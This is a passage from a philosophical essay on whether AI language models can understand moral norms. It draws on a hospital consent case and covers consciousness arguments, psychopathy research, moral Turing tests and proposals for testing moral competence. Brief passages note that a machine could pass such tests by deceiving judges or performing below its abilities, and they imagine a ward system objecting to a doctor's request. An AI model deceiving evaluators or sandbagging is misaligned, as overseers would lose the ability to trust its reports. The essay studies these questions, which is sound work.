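Acting *from* the principles looks harder for a system that feels nothing. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls wanted this because he worried about citizens who comply only as long as it suits them and would defect once the balance of power shifted. Such compliance is flawed because it is fragile, not because it lacks a certain feeling. The sense of justice therefore requires a disposition that holds robustly across a wide range of circumstances, including those where breaking the principles would be advantageous.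 Training might give a system such a disposition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that we can't verify other people's motives either, and that Rawls wanted a conception of the person that didn't depend on any disputed theory of the mind.

The argument works well for Rawls's purpose, which was to say who can be trusted to cooperate on fair terms, but less well as an account of acting from duty. If Kant's shopkeeper lived in a town where every case of overcharging came to light, his honesty would be extremely robust and still not come from duty. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a monitor that intercepts any proposed action that breaks the rules could help support a system's commitment. With such a monitor, a system on the ward might never press an informed patient who has refused, even if it proposed to every time. Robustness has to have the right source, and a system that keeps to the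 norm because it recognizes what the patient's refusal means differs from one that keeps to it because a filter blocks violations.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also hold that a sense of justice has to persist, as Rawls attributed it to people over a complete life. They say that an instance of a language model that runs for a few minutes might have experiences during that time, but they are not sure that the idea of a "momentary" person makes sense. A system with a lasting sense of justice would need memory, continuing commitments and stable dispositions. A model on its own lacks these, so the software around it would have to supply them. Understanding a norm, like deliberating, seems to require less. A nurse who loses her memory every night may still understand a norm, even though she can't keep a commitment she made last week.

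That helps explain why they deny that present systems have a sense of justice, though they are impressed by how well these systems discuss moral theories and pick out what matters in new cases. They doubt that a bare transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, will ever have one. They also think that the memory and tools now built around transformers are not enough, and that a sense of justice won't emerge by itself as models improve. Developers would have to design and train a system to have a stable one.

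### How much is enough?

Hills requires the six abilities only "to at least some extent", so one nurse can understand the norm better than another. For Sliwa, how well someone understands depends on how much she knows, and how much she must know to count as understanding depends on the context. Someone may truly say at a dinner party that she understands why smoking causes lung cancer, but hesitate to say it at a conference of lung specialists. The generality constraint also allows for degrees, because a system may be able to recombine its concepts over a narrow or a wide range. A system may also separate moral from conventional norms in easy cases but not in hard ones.

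For Rawls, people can have a better or worse sense of justice, but everyone who has it to the minimum degree that full cooperation requires is an equal citizen, and having more of it brings no higher standing. Wallach and Vallor's definition, as Semler reports it, names no such minimum, so it is hard to say whether ordinary people meet it.

If understanding comes in degrees, a hospital shouldn't expect a yes or no answer about whether the language model understands the norm. A model that distinguishes the woman's refusal from that of the patient who has confused her drugs understands something about why refusals count. If it also detects that another patient is refusing only because her son told her to, it understands more. Whether that is enough depends on which patients it will advise on and whether a nurse will check its advice.

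## Whether understanding wrongness requires consciousness, feeling or concern

Suppose the nurse goes back to the woman, who has already refused the antibiotic twice, and explains again what it would do. The woman turns her face to the wall. The nurse feels ashamed, and after that she doesn't need a consent policy to understand why a clear refusal should end the matter. A language model can describe this scene, including the shame, but nobody has shown that it feels anything when it does. Many philosophers think a system that feels nothing can't understand what was wrong with the visit, even if it explains the wrong well.

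These philosophers differ on what understanding wrongness requires. Phenomenal consciousness covers experience of any kind, even the look of a white wall. Sentience, as most of them use the word, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Moral emotions, such as guilt and indignation, are more specific still. Concern is caring about what happens to someone, and philosophers disagree about whether it has to involve feeling. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but unable to suffer, which would satisfy only some of these philosophers.

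### Deliberating without experience

In 2009, Himma argued that moral agency presupposes consciousness. One can set out the argument like this:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
2. Choosing freely requires deliberation, and knowing right from wrong requires an understanding of moral concepts and principles.
3. Only a conscious being can deliberate or understand.
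4. Therefore only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

Only the third premise matters here. Himma grants that his definition of a moral agent doesn't mention consciousness, but he thinks each capacity it lists presupposes consciousness. His reason is that it seems irrational to praise or punish something that can't feel pride or shame. That may well be true, but it connects consciousness with responsibility rather than with understanding. A nurse who had lost the ability to feel shame might still know exactly which of her patients had made an informed decision, even if there would be little point in scolding her.

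A better defence of the premise starts from what deliberation is like. When the nurse wonders whether to go back in, she is aware of the woman's beliefs and the likely complications as she weighs them. Her brain also uses information to regulate her breathing, but nobody calls that deliberation. Experience could explain the difference, but access consciousness would explain it equally well, because the nurse can reason with what she knows about the refusal but not with the signals that control her breathing. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that it needs experience.

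Semler argues that acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and that feeling is not part of any leading theory of belief. For example, a nurse's belief that an antibiotic comes in tablets leads her to the right cupboard, though there is nothing it is like to have that belief. Semler also observes that people drive without being aware of every press of the brake. This example is weaker, since the driver is conscious and probably had to pay attention while learning. It shows that a conscious being can sometimes act without conscious experience, but Semler's conclusion is about beings that never have any.

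A hospital might be a better example. Some philosophers hold that organizations are moral agents, and a hospital as an organization feels nothing when it changes its consent policy for good reasons. But its staff do feel things, as Semler acknowledges, and an opponent can say that the staff do the hospital's deliberating.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, in which the brain has a shared workspace of limited capacity, and whatever enters it becomes available to memory, speech and planning. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. If the fact that a patient has refused can enter such a structure, the model may have access to that fact in much the sense that Semler requires.

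This isn't evidence that the model has experiences. Philosophers use the word *zombie* for an imaginary duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. The nurse's zombie twin would have the same workspace as the nurse and would report its contents just as fluently. Inferring experience from a workspace requires the further premise that the right kind of workspace is enough for experience. Some supporters of the theory accept that premise, but finding a workspace in a machine doesn't support it.

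### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that act just as we do in moral matters and feel nothing. They give to charity and protect vulnerable people, and they also insult and betray one another, without empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that we can conceive of such creatures but can't coherently conceive of them as moral agents. Algorithms, in her view, are zombies of a partial kind, since they take over some human decisions without any human feeling. Her argument is roughly this:

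1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, and an agent can act for a moral reason only if it cares about it.
2. A being that can't feel pleasure or pain can't care about anything.
3. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. Therefore algorithms can't act for moral reasons and aren't moral agents.

The second premise comes from David Hume, who held that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an internal laboratory. When we consider injuring someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, and when we imagine making a friend happy, the thought pleases us. Without any of this, a system's "values" are just items on a list, perhaps ranked by number, which is a fair description of the values in MedEthEx.

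Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has no idea what "hurts" means to her. For Véliz, understanding requires some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, but not the same experience. Somebody who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour.

A few of Véliz's remarks about algorithms are out of date. She wrote in 2021 that one can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it, but a carer can now change a language model's verdict by telling it that the patient has confused her drugs. Véliz could reply that the carer has only given the model another input, but the same is true when the carer tells the nurse. So the difference between the model and the nurse has to be sentience, which Véliz's argument mainly relies on anyway.

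Semler replies that there is more to the concept of pain than how pain feels. When we think about other people's pain, we use a *third-person* concept. A being that had never been in pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. We also don't usually understand what others go through by consulting our own experience. If someone claimed to understand depression because they had been sad, a person with depression could rightly object. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that another person is one. We think it wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we don't know what its suffering is like. Semler even sees a danger in the opposite view, because a man could too easily excuse himself for not understanding what his female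 colleagues put up with by saying he has never been a woman at work.

One reply is that everyone in these examples has felt *something*. Perhaps Mel can extend her understanding to depression only because she starts with some experience of suffering, as Véliz suggests. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could is partly speculative. She then asks defenders of the requirement to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt any, and how a little acquaintance with pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

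Semler develops the point with her own example of a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can say why, and offers its victim compensation. It lacks only a sense of what being harmed feels like, and Semler can't see why that should stop us from holding it responsible. But her description already assumes what Véliz denies, that the zombie *knows* it did wrong. A reader who agrees with Véliz will say that it has only produced the right sentences and offered appropriate compensation.

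Véliz might answer Semler's two questions as follows. The zombie can say that hurting people is wrong because pain is bad, and that pain is bad because people try hard to avoid it. But people avoid pain because of how it feels, and the zombie has never felt it. It knows that there is a reason against hurting people but doesn't know what the reason is, rather like the trainee who has the sister's word that pressing a patient would be wrong. This seems a serious gap in its understanding of norms against cruelty.

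The norm about refusals is different. If a carer crushes the antibiotic into the woman's yoghurt and she never finds out, she suffers nothing, but the carer has still wronged her. It is wrong because the decision was hers, and one doesn't obviously need to have been in pain to grasp that. Semler similarly holds that abstract concepts such as equality don't depend on experience. Véliz might answer that decisions matter only because they belong to beings whose lives can go well or badly for them. But that is a fact about the patient, which a system could know without being such a being itself. So an unfeeling system might understand some moral norms much better than others.

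Semler concedes that an agent without consciousness might have a poorer conception of what makes acts wrong, and that her argument won't convince people whose theories of responsibility give emotion a central place. She says she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who insist on consciousness. That is a reasonable result in a philosophical debate, but it gives a hospital no positive reason to think that its model understands what makes acts wrong.

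### Red and wrong

Raffaele Rodogno's argument concerns the concept of wrongness itself. It appears in "Robots and the Limits of Morality", his 2016 chapter in *Social Robots*, and Semler's account of it comes to this:

1. To have the concept *morally wrong*, one must know when certain emotions are appropriate.
2. One can't fully know this without having felt such emotions, just as one can't fully grasp *red* without having seen it.
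3. A robot without feelings has never had these emotions.
4. Therefore it doesn't fully grasp what "morally wrong" means.

Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she can't grasp why some colours seem calming, because that depends on how they look. On this view, a language model trained on a million complaints about overbearing doctors is in the same position with wrongness.

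Semler thinks it absurd to say that the blind woman lacks the concept of red because she misses a few inferences. Semler compares her to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, and Semler thinks they take for granted that she already had the concept. The blind woman can also learn some of the inferences she misses. People can tell her that blue is calming, and she may work out that red suggests anger, since blood and fire are red.

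The comparison with Mary doesn't settle as much as Semler suggests, because some philosophers say that Mary has one concept of red and acquires a second when she leaves the room. Rodogno could say the same about wrongness, but he would then have to show that understanding a norm requires the second concept. People sometimes feel sure that an act is wrong when they can't say why, which suggests that we can detect something through emotion that we can't explain, though such certainty can also turn out to be prejudice. Semler points out that we often have to correct our moral feelings by reasoning, and that a decision that goes against our feelings can be a good response to reasons.

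Another difficulty for the model is that it learned when indignation is appropriate from people who have been indignant, just as the blind woman's device relies on sighted people having established which frequencies count as red. A concept learned from others is still a concept, but it is unclear how well the model could apply it to cases that nobody has yet judged. If a hospital introduced a bedside screen that asked patients every ten minutes whether they had reconsidered their refusal, a nurse who had been pestered herself would probably see at once what was wrong with it. We could test whether a system without feelings would see it too, and Semler is right that no argument about colour can tell us in advance.

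### What psychopaths know

People who lack moral emotions might provide better evidence than philosophical zombies. Psychopaths show little guilt, remorse or sympathy, though many are intelligent. If they also fail to understand wrongness, that suggests understanding it requires those emotions.

In the best-known study, *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He told them stories about children who broke moral rules, such as by hitting another child, or conventional rules, such as by talking in class. He asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, why it was bad, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. The other offenders thought that a teacher's permission made talking in class acceptable but not hitting. The psychopaths didn't draw this distinction,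 and they were less likely to explain a wrong by mentioning the victim's welfare.

The psychopaths treated the school rules as if they were moral, and said that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. One might have expected the opposite mistake, treating hitting as a mere breach of school rules. Blair suggested that they wanted to show the staff how well they had learned the rules, hoping to be released. If he was right, the study is poor evidence about what they understood, since a man who can tell the two kinds of rule apart may still treat both as moral when he thinks his release depends on it.

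Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They asked 109 inmates with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort acts into those that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them and those that would not. The inmates knew beforehand how many acts belonged in each group, so they couldn't make themselves look good by calling everything morally wrong. An inmate's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, but some individual components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

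This study is much better than Blair's because it is larger and better designed, and it removes most of the support that Blair's seemed to give. It leaves open whether the inmates understood *why* the acts were wrong, since someone can distinguish hitting from talking in class by remembering which one upsets people. Véliz takes this view of psychopaths, who she says can report what others think is right and wrong without having any moral convictions of their own. Semler replies that they may understand morality perfectly well and not care, or that they may be bad at governing their own conduct for reasons unrelated to empathy.

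Psychopaths have experiences. Véliz accepts this, and says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient. She cites research linking callousness with a high tolerance of pain, and suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people. That correlation is far from enough to show what a being with no sentience at all could understand.

### Autism and two kinds of empathy

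In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that empathy isn't what makes someone a moral agent. Psychopaths lack empathy, and researchers at the time commonly said that autistic people did too. Yet many autistic people are conscientious and think hard about what they owe to others. So a lack of empathy can't explain the psychopath's moral failings. Kennett sided with Kant against Hume, and held that a moral agent needs to be moved by the thought that something is a reason.

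Elisa Aaltola answered in 2014 that the argument treats two kinds of empathy as one. As Semler reports, Aaltola distinguishes *cognitive* empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is thinking or feeling, from *affective* empathy, feeling something of it oneself. On her account, psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, while autistic people are the other way round. A psychopath might see that the woman dreads another visit and use this to wear her down. An autistic nurse might miss the signs of dread but be distressed on learning of it. If Aaltola is right, the moral agents are the people with affective empathy, and Kennett's evidence supports Hume after all.

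More recent research counts against Kennett's premise and only partly supports Aaltola's. Ido Shalev and colleagues (2022) gave questionnaires to several thousand autistic and non-autistic adults and found that people whose emotional empathy was high relative to their cognitive empathy were more likely to be autistic. That fits Aaltola's description on average. But empathy varies a great deal among autistic people, partly because of alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. A 2019 review by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues put its prevalence at about 50 per cent among autistic people and 5 per cent among others. When Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2010 while someone close to them received a painful stimulus, weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself. The sociologist Damian Milton has also argued that the misunderstanding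 is mutual, since non-autistic people often misread autistic people.

So autistic people as a group are not the example Kennett needed of moral agency without affective empathy. They also do not show that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler notes that nobody has found a person with no affective empathy, so there is no direct evidence about whether such a person could be a moral agent. She thinks cognitive empathy would be enough, because it would make all the morally relevant facts available.

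### Judging it wrong and not caring

Picture a nurse who agrees that it is wrong to press informed patients, can explain why, and is not moved in the slightest. She presses them whenever it suits her and feels no reluctance. Philosophers call such a person an *amoralist*. According to *motivational internalism*, she can't exist, because whoever sincerely judges that an act is wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it, even if other motives are stronger. Together with two claims in the spirit of Véliz's argument, internalism would rule out moral judgement in any system without feelings:

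1. Nobody judges that an act is wrong without having some motivation to avoid it.
2. Nobody has such a motivation without a desire.
3. Nothing that is incapable of feeling has desires.
4. Therefore nothing that is incapable of feeling judges that an act is wrong.

David Brink, who defended the amoralist in the 1980s, thought the first premise was false because we can plainly imagine her. Internalists reply that she uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith supported this reply with the example of a blind person who uses a machine to name colours reliably. He argued that fluent use can't settle whether this person has colour concepts, or whether the amoralist has the concept of wrongness, because that is the point in dispute. Smith is right about this, but his example doesn't show that the amoralist lacks the concept,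 and if Semler is right about the blind woman, it suggests that she has it.

Smith defended a weaker claim, that someone who judges an act wrong is motivated to avoid it *unless she is practically irrational*. On this view, a nurse who is too depressed to care about anything can still know that the third visit was wrong. Adina Roskies (2003) argued against stricter forms of internalism by citing real patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Some of these patients make ordinary moral judgements when asked but often don't act on them, and they lack the usual bodily responses to upsetting pictures. Critics doubt that they have no moral motivation, but their cases still make it harder to insist that motivation is part of every moral judgement.

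The third premise is just as doubtful. Semler points out that on the most popular account, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Her example is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Wanting it need not feel like anything to Thea. One may object that she wants the marker only as a means to something else, and that if we keep asking what for, we will reach something she would enjoy. Semler answers that even if we do, Thea isn't feeling that enjoyment when she wants the marker. She adds that most philosophers deny that people act only for pleasure. A being that got no pleasure from anything might even have more desires for other people's good than for its own, since it would gain so little from satisfying selfish desires.

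Véliz can fairly reply that this counts too many things as desires. A thermostat has a state that combines with information about the temperature to turn on the heating, but it doesn't want the room to be warm. Véliz makes a similar complaint about AI researchers who speak of a system's "drives". The word suggests the pull that a person feels, but the researchers have described only a tendency to pursue certain goals.

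But a functional account can require much more than a thermostat has. Suppose a system that manages the ward is meant to stop anyone from pressing patients who have made an informed refusal. It cancels a third visit to the woman, then notices that the pharmacy's automatic reminders will have the same effect and stops those too. When a doctor asks it to send the woman's sister in to persuade her, it objects. The system combines its goal with many different beliefs and pursues it despite obstacles that nobody listed. This is far closer to wanting her left in peace. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, proposes something similar, holding that a moral machine needs empathy and a desire to be moral, but not a humanlike consciousness. This empathy can be quite practical, such as recognizing distress in someone's voice, or telling a toddler from a magazine rack before rushing to help.

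It also matters what the agent desires. Semler describes an unfeeling agent that helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. Smith would call this a fetish. He argued that a good person cares directly about people, not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. If Smith is right, the system on the ward should want this woman's decision to stand, not only want to do what is right. Semler's account is compatible with this, because she allows that an agent without consciousness can want others to be well off.

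Véliz would still deny that the system's goals are its own, because it can't feel that it approves of them. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen also points to plausible views on which autonomy entails phenomenal consciousness, though he mainly urges philosophers to examine the connection more closely. However, approval may be more like a judgement than a feeling, since the nurse approves of the consent policy all day but rarely feels anything about it.

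If such a system has no feelings, it might still want the woman's refusal respected, work to bring that about and correct itself after a failure, but it certainly couldn't mind the failure or be sorry for it. Patients may reasonably prefer a carer who would be sorry. That can be a good reason to want a nurse at the bedside, even if the system understands perfectly well why nobody should have gone back in.

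## What human ratings of a system's moral answers show

Patients may want a carer who would be sorry for a mistake, but people who read moral answers without knowing who wrote them often prefer a machine's. Suppose a hospital showed several hundred people the language model's advice about the woman who refuses the antibiotic, next to a nurse's, and most of them preferred the model's. Their preference would show that the advice reads well, but whether it also showed anything about the model's understanding would depend on what else could have caused it.

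### A Turing test for morality

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) considers a version in which the interrogator may ask only about morality. The machine passes if interrogators can't identify it more often than they would by guessing. People can run this test without first agreeing on which moral theory is right. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian could run it together even if they disagree about why the carer should accept the woman's refusal.

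Allen and his co-authors doubted their own test because it rewards the ability to explain oneself. Julie, the nurse who always does the right thing but can't explain it, might do worse than a glib machine. If the judge instead saw descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with all clues to their identity removed, the machine could fail by behaving too well. For example, if nurses sometimes press an informed patient at the end of a long shift and the machine never does, a judge will soon learn to identify the machine. They therefore suggested a comparative test, in which the judge says which of the two is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. This version worried them too, because a machine could pass despite a few dreadful acts if it also did many good ones, and because ordinary human conduct is a low standard.

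In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to basing the test on imitation. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning. It may also have to perform below its abilities. If most nurses would miss that a patient has confused two drugs, a machine that notices would have to keep quiet to pass. The comparative test solves this last problem but not the other two.

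Arnold and Scheutz argue for verification, which means designers should build a system that represents its norms explicitly so that other people can check how it reaches its decisions. This is a sensible requirement for a machine that will work on a hospital ward, but it doesn't measure understanding either. The rulebook program would easily meet it, and nobody can yet read a language model's norms from its weights.

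For years the test was hypothetical. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) still thought that machines capable of following moral principles, "let alone understanding them", were a remote prospect. By 2023, anyone with an internet connection could try the test on a language model.

### Ten pairs of answers

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) believed their study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, was the first to try either version systematically. They used ten short scenarios. In five, someone commits a moral wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and in the other five, someone breaks a convention, for example by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Undergraduates on a philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers picked the best answer for each scenario. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time,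 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer every time.

The researchers then gave the ten pairs of answers to 286 American adults without telling them that a machine had written one answer in each pair. For each pair, participants said which answer was better on ten qualities, or that they had no preference. Scores for each quality ranged from −10, for always choosing GPT-4, to +10, for always choosing the student. The median score was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement with the answer, and −1 for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Compassion scores showed no reliable difference between the two.

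Averaged over all ten qualities, the median score was −1.4. The researchers call this a large effect because so many participants favoured GPT-4. But each of them favoured it only slightly. A participant who had a preference about every pair would score −1.4 by choosing GPT-4 about 57 per cent of the time.

Only seven participants guessed that some of the answers came from a machine. The researchers then told everyone that a machine had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, the possibility that had led Allen and his co-authors to propose the comparison. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have made them recognizable. Participants mostly mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter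 longer.

The experiment measured which paragraphs people preferred and whether they could tell who had written them. Its scenarios could hardly have tested understanding, since condemning an armed robbery requires little of it. GPT-4's answer about the robbery added that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm". A reader may find that intelligent without asking whether it helps explain why holding people at gunpoint is wrong. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that such models have moral intelligence, and point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They worry that people will trust the models' advice too readily.

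Later work makes even the preference harder to interpret. A peer-reviewed reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes it to style. In further experiments, listed by Google DeepMind as *A moral Turing test*, people again detected the machine more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had made it, whether or not one had. Length, typos and words such as "lives" and "save" also made a difference. If people rate the advice about the antibiotic more highly when they believe a nurse wrote it, their rating partly reflects their opinion of nurses.

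### The machine and the Ethicist

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's moral advice with that of an expert ethicist, a stronger rival than a student on an introductory course. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes their two studies. In the first, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of other people. In the second, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the column "The Ethicist" for the *New York Times*. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Nuance was the only measure on which the two did not differ significantly.

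According to Scientific American, the preprint said that language models had in some respects reached "human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published paper's title refers only to *perceived* moral expertise, which is what the study measured. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that people should treat such findings with caution because the Ethicist's questions are so difficult.

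A rating is good evidence only if the rater can tell a right answer from a wrong one. There is some reason to think the ethicists who checked GenEth's answers could do this. But when a letter to the Ethicist is so difficult that a rater doesn't know what its writer should do, the rater can say only which reply is more convincing. Ratings are therefore better evidence that an adviser is bad than that it is good. If most of the 900 raters had found GPT-4o's advice monstrous, that would have been a reason not to use it.

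"Thoughtful" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the advice or the adviser. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, the philosopher Anthony Beavers says that his phone may be smart, but he doesn't consider it thoughtful or wise. People who call a paragraph thoughtful may mean only that it mentions several considerations and has a polite tone.

Even expert raters couldn't tell from one good answer which rule had produced it. For example, they would give top marks to a paragraph about a 34-year-old woman even if the same system pressures everyone over eighty.

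### Why not let behaviour decide?

One may reply that we can only ever judge understanding from behaviour. The nurse's colleagues conclude that she understands why refusals count, and they have only her words and actions to judge by. Turing noted that instead of arguing for ever about whether other people think, we politely assume that they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts that Descartes treated the appropriate use of words as the only reliable outward sign of thought. He believed that a machine might utter particular phrases in response to particular stimuli, but could never reply sensibly in all the situations that people can handle. Language models now reply sensibly in so many of these situations that anyone who accepts Descartes's sign has to take seriously the idea that the models think.

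The philosopher John Danaher argues from behaviour to moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. His *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) defends what he calls *ethical behaviourism*:

1. If a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that we agree has moral status, we should grant the robot the same status.
2. Robots can come to behave in this way.
3. Therefore robots can come to have a claim to moral status.

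Moral status may well consist in the capacity to suffer, and Danaher doesn't say that it consists in behaviour. But behaviour is what convinces us that a dog can suffer, and he thinks it would be inconsistent to reject the same evidence from a robot because of its material or origin.

By a parallel argument, a system that consistently behaves like someone with moral understanding should count as having it. This would rightly stop people from dismissing the language model just because it runs on silicon. But mistakes about understanding have different consequences from mistakes about moral status. It makes sense to be generous with moral status because we may cruelly mistreat a robot that can suffer if we deny it that status, whereas patients may suffer if a hospital credits the model with an understanding it lacks.

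Danaher's argument also requires consistent equivalence, which is much more than a good rating. Ten paragraphs or fifty letters are far too few to show it. A behaviourist could therefore agree that the hospital should keep questioning the model about new patients before deciding anything.

A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can be good or poor evidence of understanding, depending on how it was produced. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on the *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, gives their example of someone who gets an exam answer right by copying from a classmate. The correct answer is not evidence that the person knows the subject. An unusual origin can likewise be a reason to doubt what a robot's behaviour is evidence of, even if Danaher is right that it is no reason to deny the robot moral status. A nurse could rarely explain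 consent well without understanding it, but a model trained on other people's explanations may be able to.

### A table with every answer in it

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the reply. When the judge types another, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly for the whole hour, yet Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

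A version of Block's example set on the ward would explain why the woman's decision is her own, and why the carer should go back to the patient who has confused her drugs. It could answer every follow-up question about either of them without doing any reasoning about them. Unlike the Chinese room, which is meant to show that no program is enough for understanding, Block's example counts against only one way of producing the right behaviour.

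Nobody could build Block's machine. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block needs only a conceivable counterexample, because he is attacking the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for sensible behaviour. But the counterexample does little to weaken the view of someone like Danaher, who treats behaviour as evidence. If we met something that could discuss refusals sensibly for an hour, we could be sure it wasn't using Block's table.

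The language model can't be Block's machine, because a hundred billion weights can't store 10^100 conversations. It has to produce most of its answers by some more general method. But the weights can easily store the cases that textbooks repeat, and a competent patient who refuses treatment on religious grounds is one of the most familiar in medical ethics. The model may look up its answer about her and use a different method, with better or worse results, for a patient unlike any in the textbooks. However highly people rate its answer about her, they can't tell from that answer whether the model looked it up or used a more general method.

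### Questions that nobody has answered before

In their February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows of her language, and performance, which is how she uses it. A tired speaker may garble a sentence she would normally get right, so one bad performance doesn't prove that she lacks competence. Haas and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite case, in which a model performs well without the competence that would explain a similar performance in a person. Joshua May, a co-author, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) that he doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

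The facsimile problem arises because models' training data includes most of the moral test questions that people have devised, along with commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The donor has no sexual relationship with a relative, though the plan may sound like incest because the baby would be the son's genetic half-sibling. The plan does raise moral questions, such as whether the son felt free to say no and what the family will tell the child. But a model that condemns it as incest may be reacting to words that usually accompany a taboo.

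A tester might give the model a hospital chart which says that a patient "refused her antibiotic" because she had already had that day's dose. A model that responds with a paragraph on respecting her autonomy has recognized the phrase but missed her reason for refusing. Testers have to keep inventing such questions, because later models may be trained on any that are published.

Haas and colleagues call their next difficulty *moral multidimensionality*. Even choosing a dish in a restaurant can involve animal welfare, cost, health and family custom. Deceiving one's husband is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps his surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose sets of cases in which testers change one detail at a time, including both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, the verdict should change if the woman has confused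 her drugs, but not if her bed is by the window.

The testers should also vary the wording and format of their questions, because models can be *brittle*. In one study that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had already begun to assess several dimensions of moral competence.

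Someone still has to decide which details ought to matter, and people disagree. This disagreement is part of what Haas and colleagues call *pluralism*. UAB describes pluralism as the variation in moral norms between cultures and areas of life, and says a global effort may be needed to develop tests for different cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* instead describes it as a problem with the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of their own.

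Both problems could arise over the woman's antibiotic. Families have a much larger say in medical decisions in some countries than in others, so a reasonable answer from one country may score badly on a test written in another. But if the model tells one carer that the decision is the patient's alone and tells another that her family should make it, it may have adapted to their countries or only to how they worded the question. A nurse who moved abroad might also change her advice, but she could say what had changed.

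## Testing whether verdicts depend on the moral considerations

A tester can follow Haas and colleagues' proposal and change one detail of the woman's case at a time. If the language model bases its verdict on what matters morally, adding that she has confused her drugs should be able to change the verdict, but adding that her bed is by the window should not.

A relevant detail can change the verdict but doesn't always, so the tester learns more from how often the model gives each answer than from a single answer. Suppose the model answers "accept" in 90 out of 100 runs of the original case. It passes if that number falls to 20 when the woman has confused her drugs, but fails if it falls to 60 when her bed is by the window, even though most of its answers are still right.

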